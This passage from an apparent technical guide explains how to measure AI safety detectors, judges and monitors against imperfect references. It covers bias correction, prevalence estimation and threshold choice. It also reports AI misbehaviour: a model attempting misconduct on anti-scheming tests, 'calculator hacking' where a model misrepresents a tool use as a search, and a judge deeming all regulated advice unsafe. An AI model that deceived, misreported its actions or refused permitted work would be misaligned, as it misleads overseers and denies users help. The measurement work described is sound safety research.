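For the scan, this gives 100 × 50/75 = 67 caught cancers and 400 × 5/40 = 50 missed ones. The corrected sensitivity is 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%. The scan is specific but not very sensitive, although the uncorrected figures had made it look the other way round.

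The correction assumes that, among cases with the same test result, whether a case gets checked is unrelated to whether it is truly unsafe. A safety team could easily violate this assumption by having reviewers choose unflagged outputs that look suspicious or that users complained about. The reviewers would then find more misses than a random sample would, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a version that allows for other recorded influences on which cases get checked. An operator could, for example, apply the correction separately to each topic or type of account, but couldn't adjust for a reviewer's unrecorded hunch.

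Even when the assumption holds, the result may depend on one or two cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, and with one cancer, 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the definitive test. The true area under the ROC curve was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. They cite a published study of a human papillomavirus test in which the corrected sensitivity was 100% because the study found no false negatives. A single one would have reduced the figure to 70%. Likewise, if 10,000 checks in the invented service found zero, one or two misses, the cheap detector's sensitivity would come out at 100%, 91% or 83%.

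### Sending disagreements to an expert

Another way to save experts' time is to send them only the outputs on which the two detectors disagree. The invented service has 50,989 of these. The operator replaces the reference labels on these outputs with the experts' verdicts and leaves the other labels unchanged.

Having an expert review only the disagreements can raise the cheap detector's score but cannot lower it. Before the review, every disagreement counts as an error by the cheap detector. Afterwards, some count as correct, and its agreements with the reference still count as correct even where both are wrong. Even if the expert tossed a coin for each disagreement, the apparent sensitivity would rise from 48% to 98% and the apparent specificity from 95.0% to 97.4%. Most of the disagreements are outputs that only the cheap detector flagged, so the coin tosses would turn about 25,000 of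 its false alarms into hits.

With a perfect expert and independent errors, the procedure gives a sensitivity of 95.7% here, close to the true 95%. It fails when the cheap detector makes the same mistakes as the reference, because the two then agree on those outputs and the expert never sees them. This practice is called discrepant resolution, and the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* devotes an appendix to its problems. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that researchers typically advise against it because of the bias.

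A better design also sends the expert a random sample of the outputs on which the detectors agree. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* proposes a way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from such data without assuming that the errors are independent. In the invented service, the expert could find the 50 safe outputs among the 905 that both detectors flagged by checking them all. The 5 unsafe outputs among the 948,106 that neither flagged are much harder to find, and the expert would again need many thousands of checks to rule out a few hundred more like them.

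Researchers can also report the expert's findings without changing any labels. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* compares a new test for respiratory infections with an established one. The two disagreed in 86 cases, and the researchers ran a third test on those. It matched the new test 55 times and the established one 31 times. They didn't reclassify any results, because they had run the third test only on disagreements and it was also imperfect. For comparisons with an imperfect reference, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* prefers the terms positive and negative agreement to sensitivity and specificity. By that convention, the operator would say that the cheap detector has 48% positive agreement with the expensive one, which doesn't imply that the cheap one misses half of the unsafe outputs.

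### Composite references and latent-class models

A composite reference combines the verdicts of several imperfect detectors by a fixed rule. When unsafe outputs are rare, the choice of rule can greatly change the cheap detector's apparent sensitivity. Suppose the operator had two detectors like the expensive one, with independent errors. If the rule required a flag from either one, the reference would count as unsafe 990 of the 1,000 unsafe outputs and 1,997 safe ones, and the cheap detector's apparent sensitivity would fall to 35%. If the rule required flags from both, the reference would count as unsafe 810 of the unsafe outputs and one safe one, and the apparent sensitivity would be 94.9%.

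The stricter rule gives the right answer only if the 810 outputs it keeps are no easier to detect than the 190 it leaves out. Blatant cases are probably easier for every detector, so a reference made up of them would make the cheap detector look better than it is. The typhoid example shows the opposite trade-off, using a composite of two tests, one of which raises false alarms. With the composite, the apparent sensitivity stays at 53% whether or not the new test's results are correlated with those of the other reference test. This prevents the jump to 96% but understates the true sensitivity, which is 80%.

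For some hazards, such as deception, even experts can't label outputs with confidence. Latent-class models treat the true label as an unobserved variable and estimate the accuracy of several detectors from how often they agree. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) traces the approach to a model that Hui and Walter proposed in 1980.

Hui and Walter's method needs two detectors and two groups of cases with different base rates, such as traffic from new accounts and traffic from accounts with earlier violations. The six unknowns are a sensitivity and a specificity for each detector and a base rate for each group. In each group, the two detectors sort the outputs into four classes (both flag, neither flags, only the first flags, or only the second flags). The four shares add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent numbers,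 and the two groups together supply the six needed to solve for the unknowns. The equations have a second solution in which "safe" and "unsafe" are swapped, so the operator must also assume that the detectors do better than chance.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) applies this design to machine learning and forms the groups from observable scores. The method assumes that each detector has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. That may well be false for AI services, because accounts with earlier violations may send better-disguised requests, which detectors miss more often.

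The other main assumption is that the detectors' errors are independent, and copying does the most harm by violating it. If two detectors flagged exactly the same outputs, the model would fit the data perfectly by treating both as flawless. In the invented service, it would estimate a base rate of 0.19% and would not reveal the 100 missed outputs or the 999 false alarms.

Later models allow for correlated errors, but they need more detectors or more assumptions. Three detectors can give eight combinations of verdicts on an output, so one group of outputs provides seven independent proportions. If the detectors' errors are independent, the model has seven unknowns. Adding a correlation for each pair of detectors, separately for safe and unsafe outputs, creates six more unknowns, and the equations no longer have a single solution. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* handles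 this in a cancer-screening example by assuming, among other things, that the reference never produces a false positive and that its errors are independent of the screening test's. The data can't confirm these assumptions, so an operator who uses such a model should check how much the answer changes under different assumptions.

Repeated verdicts from the same AI judge aren't independent, because the judge may repeat a mistake. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) develops a latent-class model for such correlated verdicts. When judging whether answers were correct, the smallest judge accepted 78.6% of the wrong ones, so a majority vote over its repeated verdicts would also accept most wrong answers.

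### A monitor and a grader with different targets

A reference can also be unsuitable because it measures something slightly different from what the detector measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a case of this. OpenAI tests whether a monitor, itself an AI model, can recognise misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. A separate grader decides whether the misbehaviour happened, and its verdicts are the reference labels.

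On a test named Anti-Scheming, the monitor had lower sensitivity and specificity on GPT-5.4 Thinking than on the earlier GPT-5 Thinking. Staff then read samples of the apparent errors. In many of the "false alarms", the monitor had flagged generally suspicious behaviour, but the grader checked only for one particular failure. In some of the "misses", the model had attempted misconduct and then admitted it, which the grader still counted as misconduct. The monitor also made some real mistakes. OpenAI concluded that much of the decline "may reflect" this mismatch between what the monitor flagged and what the grader counted, and warned that the sensitivity figure was based on few positive cases.

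The monitor's specificity also fell on a test named Memory. In many of the apparent false alarms, the monitor flagged reasoning that mentioned a hint from memory and seemed to use it. The grader looked only at the final answer and judged that the hint had not influenced the answer, so the flag was counted as wrong. OpenAI thinks this difference may explain a substantial part of the fall, but can't rule out that the model sometimes overstated how much it had used the hint.

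OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but its staff describe reading only cases where the monitor and the grader disagreed, so their review has the weakness of discrepant resolution. Another possible cause is that the monitor had less evidence to use. GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote much shorter reasoning than GPT-5 Thinking on both tests, and OpenAI finds that monitoring generally works better when models write more. OpenAI will leave both tests out of future system cards until it has better versions.

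A mismatch can also arise inside a detector, between the problems it notes and its final verdict. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, along with the AI judge that checks its conversations. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, but the automatic check failed none of those conversations. Yet in a larger set of 220, the judge had written a note about a possible bug in 125. Its scoring form had no category for most of these problems, and the final pass-or-fail verdict didn't use the scores at all. Anyone who looked only at that verdict would have concluded that the judge had missed the defects.

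### AI judges against human labels

Developers often use an AI judge as the reference, after checking it against people on a small sample. They usually report either the share of verdicts that match or Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Several such checks date from 2026. *IndicSafe* and *IndicSafeEval* examine the safety of replies in South Asian languages, *MHSafeEval* examines harmful replies in mental-health counselling, and *EUDAIMONIA* examines replies that may break a rule about undesirable behaviour.

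| Study | Human labels | Judge's agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| *IndicSafeEval* | Two native speakers per language | Kappa 0.81 to 0.84 on safe against unsafe |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Six people, 90 replies, two labels each | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 |
| *IndicSafe* | Eighteen bilingual people, 3,000 replies | Average kappa 0.64 |
| *MHSafeEval* | Two domain experts | 77.9% to 86.8%, kappa 0.33 to 0.39 |

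The mental-health judge has about the same raw agreement as the judge in *EUDAIMONIA* but a much lower kappa. Two judges often agree by chance when one label dominates, and here chance alone would have produced roughly 65% to 80% agreement. The mental-health judge flagged 91.5% to 95.2% of the replies that the experts considered harmful, so it must have done worse on the harmless ones.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found a more extreme case when they tested six AI judges without human labels. On advice in areas such as finance, the judge Command-A gave matching safety verdicts across six languages 98.7% of the time, but scored only 0.09 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Nearly all of its verdicts were the same, so they would often have matched by chance. Another judge, Claude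 Haiku 4.5, called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give advice in regulated fields at all. More careful reading by the judges wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about the rule.

Kappa also depends on the base rate, so a detector with a high kappa on a validation set may have a lower one on real traffic. On a set where half the outputs are unsafe, the two invented detectors would have a kappa of 0.81, as high as in some of the studies above. In the invented service, where 0.1% of outputs are unsafe, they agree on 95% of outputs but their kappa is 0.03.

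People also disagree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA*, pairs of human labellers agreed on 88.9% of replies (kappa 0.76), only slightly more often than the judge agreed with them. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two AI judges and three people rated the severity of 80 samples. The judges' ratings correlated with the humans' at 0.80 for reasoning and 0.82 for final answers, while the humans' ratings correlated with each other at 0.74 and 0.78. Zhang and colleagues asked two people to look for defects in the same 80 conversations. One reported 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common, and most of the differences were real defects that one of them had missed.

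These results suggest that a good AI judge can be about as consistent as an ordinary human labeller, but that may not be accurate enough for a reference. If errors in *EUDAIMONIA* were independent and equally common on both kinds of reply, agreement of 88.9% would mean that each person erred on about 6% of replies and the judge on about 8%. A reference with a 6% error rate would give the cheap detector in the invented example an apparent sensitivity of 6%, because almost all the outputs the reference marked unsafe would be safe. People probably make fewer mistakes on everyday traffic than on test cases chosen to be informative. Still, checking a judge on 80 or 90 samples can't show that its false-positive rate is close to 0.1%.

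*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much less favourable result for four safety judges tested on the outputs of models under attack. People labelled 6,642 outputs, counting an output as harmful if the model went along with a harmful request, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked. A check of 90 labelling assignments found 95% agreement. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. One judge, JailJudge, had an area under the ROC curve between 0.48 and 0.64 on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack, so a different threshold wouldn't have helped much.

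However, the researchers sent human reviewers only the outputs that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. Of these, 1,437 (22%) were harmful, though the paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages. The test leaves out the obvious refusals that any judge would mark harmless and the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed. It shows that the four judges were poor at correcting StrongREJECT's false alarms, but doesn't show how well they would do on all the outputs. The judges are also older, specialised models, such as LlamaGuard-3 and a classifier built on Llama-2, so the result may not apply to current general-purpose judges.

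*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tests whether the judges fail together. On outputs where all the other judges were wrong, three of the judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% overall. Because half the outputs were harmful and half harmless, this may partly reflect a shared tendency towards one verdict rather than difficulty with the same particular outputs. In either case, a panel of these judges would often be unanimously wrong, as the researchers found for several kinds of harmful request.

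## Estimating how often unsafe outputs occur from a noisy detector

An operator needs the base rate to calculate a detector's precision and to check whether a new model produces unsafe outputs more often than the last one. Experts can't label a million outputs, so operators usually start with the share that a detector flags. In the invented service, 0.1% of outputs are unsafe, but the cheap detector flags 5.09%, about 51 times the true rate, and the expensive detector flags 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate. Statisticians have several ways to correct these estimates. All require some expert labels, but they differ in how they use the labels and which outputs the experts should read.

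### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

The flag rate is the base rate times the sensitivity, plus the share of safe outputs times the false-positive rate. Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides gives

flag rate − false-positive rate = base rate × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Dividing by the last bracket, and writing the false-positive rate as one minus the specificity, gives the estimator that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

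base rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the cheap detector this is (0.0509 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0009 ÷ 0.90 = 0.001, which is the true base rate of 0.1%. But the operator has to know the specificity extremely well to get this answer:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.0% | 0.10% |
| 95% | 95.1% | 0.21% |
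| 95% | 94.9% | −0.01% |
| 80% | 95.0% | 0.12% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 0.095% |

The numerator is the flag rate of 5.09% minus the false-positive rate of 5%. This difference is only 0.09 percentage points, so an error of 0.1 points in the specificity can double the estimate or turn it negative. A negative estimate means that the detector flagged fewer outputs than its assumed false-positive rate alone would produce. Rounding it up to zero would hide the problem. An error in the sensitivity affects the estimate much less because it changes only the denominator.

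In practice, the operator has to measure both error rates on a limited number of labelled cases, and a poor reference can bias them before any chance error comes in. Dobi and colleagues give an approximate formula for how chance errors combine. With b for the base rate, S for the sensitivity and F for the false-positive rate,

variance of the estimate ≈ [variance of the flag rate + b² × variance of S + (1 − b)² × variance of F] ÷ (S − F)²

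When the base rate b is tiny, uncertainty about sensitivity adds almost nothing to the estimate's variance because it is multiplied by b², while uncertainty about the false-positive rate counts nearly in full. Suppose the operator measured the cheap detector's sensitivity on 100 unsafe outputs and its false-positive rate on 10,000 safe ones. Even if both measurements matched the true rates exactly, the 95% interval for the base rate would run from −0.38% to 0.58%, and nearly all of its width would come from uncertainty about the false-positive rate.

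Labelling more safe outputs would narrow the interval only so far. Even if the operator knew both error rates exactly, the number of false alarms in a million outputs would vary by chance, and the interval would run from 0.05% to 0.15%. Experts could get an equally narrow interval without the detector by labelling about 17,000 randomly chosen outputs.

The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is known as Youden's J. The estimate's variance grows with 1/J², so Fiedler recommends checking J before trusting a corrected figure. But a high J isn't enough to make the estimate reliable when the hazard is rare. Both invented detectors have a J of about 0.9, yet the cheap detector's estimate is unreliable because its false-positive rate is 50 times the base rate.

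### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the flag rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The operator runs the cheap detector on all 1,000,000 outputs and gets a flag rate of 5.09%. Experts then label 10,000 outputs drawn at random from the same traffic. Suppose they find 10 unsafe outputs and the detector flagged 509 of the same 10,000. The detector has overcounted by 499 in 10,000, or 4.99 percentage points. Subtracting this from 5.09% leaves an estimate of 0.10%.

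The overcount is the number of false alarms minus the number of misses. If the experts are right and their sample is random, the estimate is unbiased at any sample size, regardless of why the detector erred or whether its error rates differ between topics.

The estimate can still be very imprecise. If the random sample contained 25 more false alarms, only slightly more than typical chance variation, the overcount would be 5.24 percentage points and the estimate would be −0.15%.

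A refined version, PPI++, lets the operator decide how much to rely on the detector:

base rate = experts' rate + λ × (flag rate on all outputs − flag rate on the experts' sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 gives the experts' result alone. The best λ depends on how closely the detector's verdicts follow the experts'. It is about 0.02 for the invented cheap detector and about 0.47 for the expensive one.

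Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods. They prove that in large samples ordinary prediction-powered inference has a strictly smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen when both use the same random expert sample. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ matches the most precise estimator that theory allows. Their simulations gave the same ranking. Putting the invented service into their variance formulas, with 10,000 expert labels and a detector's verdicts on another million outputs, gives these 95% margins of error around a true base rate of 0.1%:

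| Method | With the cheap detector | With the expensive detector |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.48 points | ±0.073 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.43 points | ±0.066 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±0.061 points | ±0.047 points |
| Experts' sample alone | ±0.062 points | ±0.062 points |

Using a million verdicts from the cheap detector makes the estimate about seven times less precise with either of the simpler methods, and about 1% more precise with the best one. The expensive detector narrows the margin of error by a quarter, at a cost of 100 million units. The cheap detector would be well worth using for a common hazard, because if 30% of outputs were unsafe, combining it with PPI++ would cut the experts' margin of error by more than half.

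Rogan-Gladen has the practical advantage that the labelled cases needn't be a random sample of the traffic being measured, so an operator can measure sensitivity on unsafe outputs collected elsewhere. But a detector's error rates can be measured once and applied to every new model only if they stay the same. Fiedler shows that any change in them biases the comparison between two models, and that dividing by J magnifies the bias. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the second model's true accuracy was 5 points higher, and the judge's J was 0.3 on the first model's answers and 0.6 on the second's. Correcting both models with one set of error rates gave a worse comparison than no correction, while PPI++, with labels for each model, remained fairly stable. On real biology exam questions, a shared correction put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that excluded the true difference.

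### Labelling more of the suspicious outputs

When the expert sample is random, all the methods above have too few unsafe outputs to work with. Ten thousand labels turn up about ten, and no formula can give a very precise estimate from ten cases. The cheap detector is more useful for choosing which outputs the experts read.

Suppose the experts label 5,000 of the 50,900 outputs that the cheap detector flagged and 5,000 of the 949,100 that it passed. They can expect to find about 93 unsafe outputs in the flagged group. Dividing 93 by 10,000 would give a base rate of 0.93%, which is far too high because flagged outputs make up a much larger share of the sample than of the traffic. The operator corrects for this by weighting each label by one over its chance of selection, which is about 10 for flagged outputs and 190 for the rest. The 93 unsafe outputs then represent about 947 in the full million,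 and each unsafe output found in the unflagged group adds about 190 more.

This design has a margin of error of about ±0.027 percentage points, against ±0.062 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about 53,000 labels to match it. But the margin is an average over possible samples, and a single result can be misleading. There is a 77% chance that the experts find no unsafe outputs among the 5,000 unflagged ones they label. If so, by the 3/n rule, there could still be up to about 570 among all the unflagged outputs. The operator would then have to report that the base rate is around 0.095% but could be 0.15% or more.

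Dobi and colleagues use a finer version of this design at Pinterest, with a continuous risk score in place of two groups. They measure the share of views, rather than of posts, that go to content breaking a rule. A post's chance of selection is therefore proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives every post some chance of selection, including new posts that the scoring model hasn't rated well. If a post had no chance of selection, weighting the other posts couldn't make up for its absence from the estimate. A language model labels the selected posts, and the system divides each label by the post's chance of selection. In production, this sampling method raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

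Favouring high-scoring posts too strongly when sampling makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% broke a rule, and sampled 10,000 for labelling. Weighting by the risk score as well as by views narrowed the interval by about 46%, and weighting by the square of the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. With the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled posts broke a rule, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because the few low-scoring posts in the sample represented so many others that they dominated the estimate. The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only about 100.

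Severely degrading the simulated scores made the interval 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. An out-of-date risk model therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, because the weights depend on each post's known chance of selection, not on whether its score was right.

Weighting doesn't remove errors in the labels. If a language model or an expensive detector does the labelling, the operator may still need a Rogan-Gladen correction, and must measure the labeller's error rates on a sample drawn by the same design and weighted in the same way. Suppose half of the expensive detector's 999 false alarms fall on outputs that the cheap detector also flags. The expensive detector's false-positive rate is then 1% on safe outputs that the cheap detector flags and 0.05% on other safe outputs. A validation set drawn equally from these two groups would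 show an unweighted rate of 0.53%, about five times the true 0.1%, and using that rate in the correction would give an estimated base rate of −0.38%. Weighting the validation cases by their chance of selection gives the correct rate of 0.1%. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers to measure its labeller's error rates.

### When the correction matters

Whether a raw flag rate is too high or too low depends on which kind of error is more frequent. False alarms and misses cancel out when

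base rate = false-positive rate ÷ (false-positive rate + 1 − sensitivity)

The flag rate equals the base rate when the base rate is 50% for the cheap detector and about 1% for the expensive one. The flag rate overstates base rates below these values and understates those above them.

In Dobi and colleagues' example of a 0.1% base rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate, a labeller with 90% sensitivity would measure a rate of 0.19%, which is 90% too high. The numbers are illustrative because Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential. Missed violations lower the measured rate by at most the share missed, here 10%, but the proportional inflation from false alarms grows without limit as violations become rarer.

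Pinterest normally tracks the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards and monitors the labeller's errors separately. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. For the expensive detector, the false-positive rate is more than half the measured rate. The correction is most needed for rare hazards, where it is also least precise. Dobi and colleagues therefore spend most of their validation budget on harmless content, to pin down the false-positive rate. They also treat a sudden rise as suspect until the language model has relabelled the same posts and experts have checked the positives that contribute most to the rise.

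The correction may change almost nothing when a hazard is common. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 31,132 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to an AI agent. Their detector flagged 26.1% as having a security vulnerability. In a validation set of 200 skills, two researchers found 63 vulnerable ones. The detector had missed 11 of these and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137. These counts give a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, so the Rogan-Gladen correction raises the estimate from 26.1% to about 26.4%.

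The two figures agree because the detector's false alarms and misses nearly cancel, not because it is especially accurate. At its error rates, they cancel fully when about 25% of skills are vulnerable. If only 1% were vulnerable, the same detector would flag 6.6% of skills.

The correction still shows how uncertain the figure is. With only 200 labelled skills, the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 31%. Liu and colleagues give a range of 23% to 30%, partly because their detector's verdicts changed when they reran it or reworded its instructions. The definition of unsafe matters about as much as these errors. Some flagged skills are legitimate security-testing tools, and excluding that category lowers the flagged share to 24.8%.

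The ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied shows the opposite error, a large undercount. In one batch of conversations, its automatic check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people had found. Pooled over several batches, it caught about 18%. If a check with a sensitivity of 18% to 22% flagged 10% of conversations and never raised a false alarm, the true share of faulty conversations would be 45% to 56%. With a specificity of 95%, it would be 29% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues present this three- to sixfold undercount only as an illustration. They hadn't measured specificity, and their sensitivity figure was the share of recurring problems caught, while the formula needs the share of faulty conversations caught.

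In the batch where the automatic check flagged nothing and missed all 23 confirmed defects, the Rogan-Gladen formula returns a defect rate of zero if the operator assumes a sensitivity of 20% and no false alarms. Prediction-powered inference would still give a usable estimate, because with no flags to average, its estimate is the defect rate the experts found.

### OpenAI's estimates from resampled conversations

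A developer may want to know the base rate before releasing a model, when there is no traffic to sample. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took anonymised user conversations with the earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed the last reply, and had the new model write another. An AI grader then labelled the new replies. OpenAI estimated from these labels that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate the harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. The estimate leaves out other safeguards, such as filters on the model's output. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.5 with conversations from GPT-5.4 Thinking.

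In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked forecasts of this kind against real traffic after release. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and finalised their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. Across the releases they studied, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For harassment, the revised forecast was 36.5 per 100,000 and the rate in real traffic was 63.4.

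Resampled representative conversations also predicted changes between releases better than OpenAI's usual test prompts, which it selects because earlier models handled them badly. In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the resampled conversations predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the test prompts 7 times.

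The forecast had more trouble beating a baseline that assumed rates would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was closer than this baseline to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better on average on the researchers' main statistical score. It did better in the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially, coming closer in 8 of them. Its worst failure was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

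Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, such as how the tools behaved. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by changes in what users asked. A new model with new abilities could attract quite different requests, and old conversations can't show how it would answer them.

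The check against real traffic can miss the grader's errors, because the same grader labelled both the simulated and the real replies. If it wrongly flags harmless replies at the same rate in both sets, the forecast and the outcome are inflated together and still agree. The published rates are the grader's flag rates, with no correction for its mistakes. For harassment, a false-positive rate of 0.03% would account for 30 of the 47 flagged outputs per 100,000. If the grader also caught 90% of real violations, the true rate would be about 18 per 100,000. The four decimal places in 99.9534% are therefore justified as a measure of the true rate only if the grader's false-positive rate is known to within about 0.0001 percentage points.

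Comparisons between models are safer. If the grader has the same error rates on both models, subtracting one flag rate from the other cancels the false alarms, and dividing the result by J gives the difference in how often the models produce unsafe outputs. OpenAI uses the estimates mainly to look for large increases from one model to the next. But a grader's error rates can change with the model it grades, as they did for the judges in Fiedler's study, and when unsafe outputs are this rare, a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point in those error rates could look like a real increase.

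Very rare failures still can't be measured. OpenAI says that its method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing conversations that are more likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for that choice, much as Pinterest does. This requires a score that is higher for dangerous conversations. If a new kind of failure occurs in conversations that look ordinary, the sampling will pick few of them, and each one it picks will have a very large weight in the estimate.

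## Choosing a detector and setting its threshold

Per million outputs, the invented service's cheap detector misses 50 unsafe outputs and raises 49,950 false alarms, while the expensive one misses 100 and raises 999. To choose between them, the operator has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and account for what the checks cost.

### Expected cost

Let M be the cost of a miss, A the cost of a false alarm and K the cost of checking one output. With b for the base rate, S for the sensitivity and F for the false-positive rate, the average cost per output is

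expected cost = b × (1 − S) × M + (1 − b) × F × A + K

Suppose for now that checks are free. The cheap detector avoids 50 misses but raises 48,951 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss costs more than 48,951 ÷ 50, or about 979, false alarms. The operator could also do without a detector, either passing everything and accepting 1,000 misses or blocking everything and accepting 999,000 false alarms. Comparing all four options gives these ranges:

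| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.1 | Pass everything |
| 1.1 to 979 | Expensive detector |
| 979 to about 19,000 | Cheap detector |
| More than about 19,000 | Block everything |

Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology queries when it released Fable 5 resembles the last row.

Checking everything costs 1 million units with the cheap detector and 100 million with the expensive one. The expensive detector raises 48,951 fewer false alarms, so avoiding each one costs about 2,022 extra units. If a false alarm costs less than that, the cheap detector is better no matter what a miss costs.

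When checks cost something, the ratio of the cost of a miss (M) to the cost of a false alarm (A) is no longer enough to choose a detector. Suppose M is 200 times A. If A is 1,000 units, the total cost is 61 million units with the cheap detector and 121 million with the expensive one. If A is 5,000 units, the totals are 301 million and 205 million, so the expensive detector has the lower total cost.

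The formula counts all misses equally, though some are worse than others. Karne argues that catching a harmful request adds nothing if the model would have refused it anyway. Leaving out those requests can change which detector looks best. On indirectly worded requests that the model refused, Karne's linear probe did slightly better than WildGuard, a text classifier that caught 63%. On those that the model answered, WildGuard caught 47%, more than twice as many as the probe. An operator who counts only the harmful answers would prefer WildGuard if the extra catches justify running a separate model.

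### The threshold that minimises cost

The same reasoning applies to each output. Flagging is worthwhile if the expected cost of passing the output, which is its probability of being unsafe times M, exceeds the expected cost of flagging it, which is its probability of being safe times A. In terms of odds, the operator should flag when the odds that the output is unsafe exceed A ÷ M. By Bayes' rule those odds are the likelihood ratio times b ÷ (1 − b), so the rule becomes

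flag if likelihood ratio > (A ÷ M) × (1 − b) ÷ b

The last term is the odds, before any check, that an output is safe, which are 999 to 1 in the hypothetical service. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the operator should flag outputs whose likelihood ratio is above about 10.

This rule uses the likelihood ratio at the output's own score. That ratio is lower for an output that barely crosses the threshold than the average across all alarms, which include outputs with very high scores. An operator who looks only at the average will therefore tend to set the threshold too low.

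*CT0* (2026) gives results for a fast request classifier at two thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 raised its sensitivity from 88.9% to 95.5% and its false-positive rate from 6.7% to 16.2%. On the test set, the change caught 132 more harmful requests and raised 20 more false alarms, but this ratio is favorable only because the set has 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones. The likelihood ratio of the newly flagged requests is 6.6 ÷ 9.5, or about 0.7, so scores in this range are more typical of harmless requests than of harmful ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, the lower threshold would catch 66 more harmful requests per million and raise about 95,000 more false alarms, or some 1,440 for each extra catch. Because the test set has so few harmless requests, the true number of false alarms per extra catch could be a third lower or higher.

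Lowering the threshold also can't recover a signal that the score doesn't contain. Karne found 344 harmful requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. Even at a false-positive rate of 10%, the text classifiers missed more than a third of these on average.

### Capping false alarms

Many operators can't assign a cost to a miss, especially one that might help someone build a weapon. They can instead set the highest false-positive rate they will accept and maximize sensitivity within that limit. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, among all rules with the same false-positive rate, the most sensitive is the one that flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios. The cost rule also ranks cases by likelihood ratio, so the two approaches differ only in how they set the threshold.

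A cap on the false-alarm rate therefore implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody states one. When Jacob and colleagues loosened the cap on their prompt-injection detector from 0.1% to 0.5%, its sensitivity rose from 65.3% to 87.8%. In the invented service, this would catch 225 more unsafe outputs and raise 3,996 more false alarms, about 18 for each extra catch. An operator who kept the 0.1% cap would be treating a miss as less bad than about 18 false alarms. If unsafe outputs were ten times rarer, that number would be about 178. An operator who believes a miss is far worse than that should loosen the cap or find a better detector.

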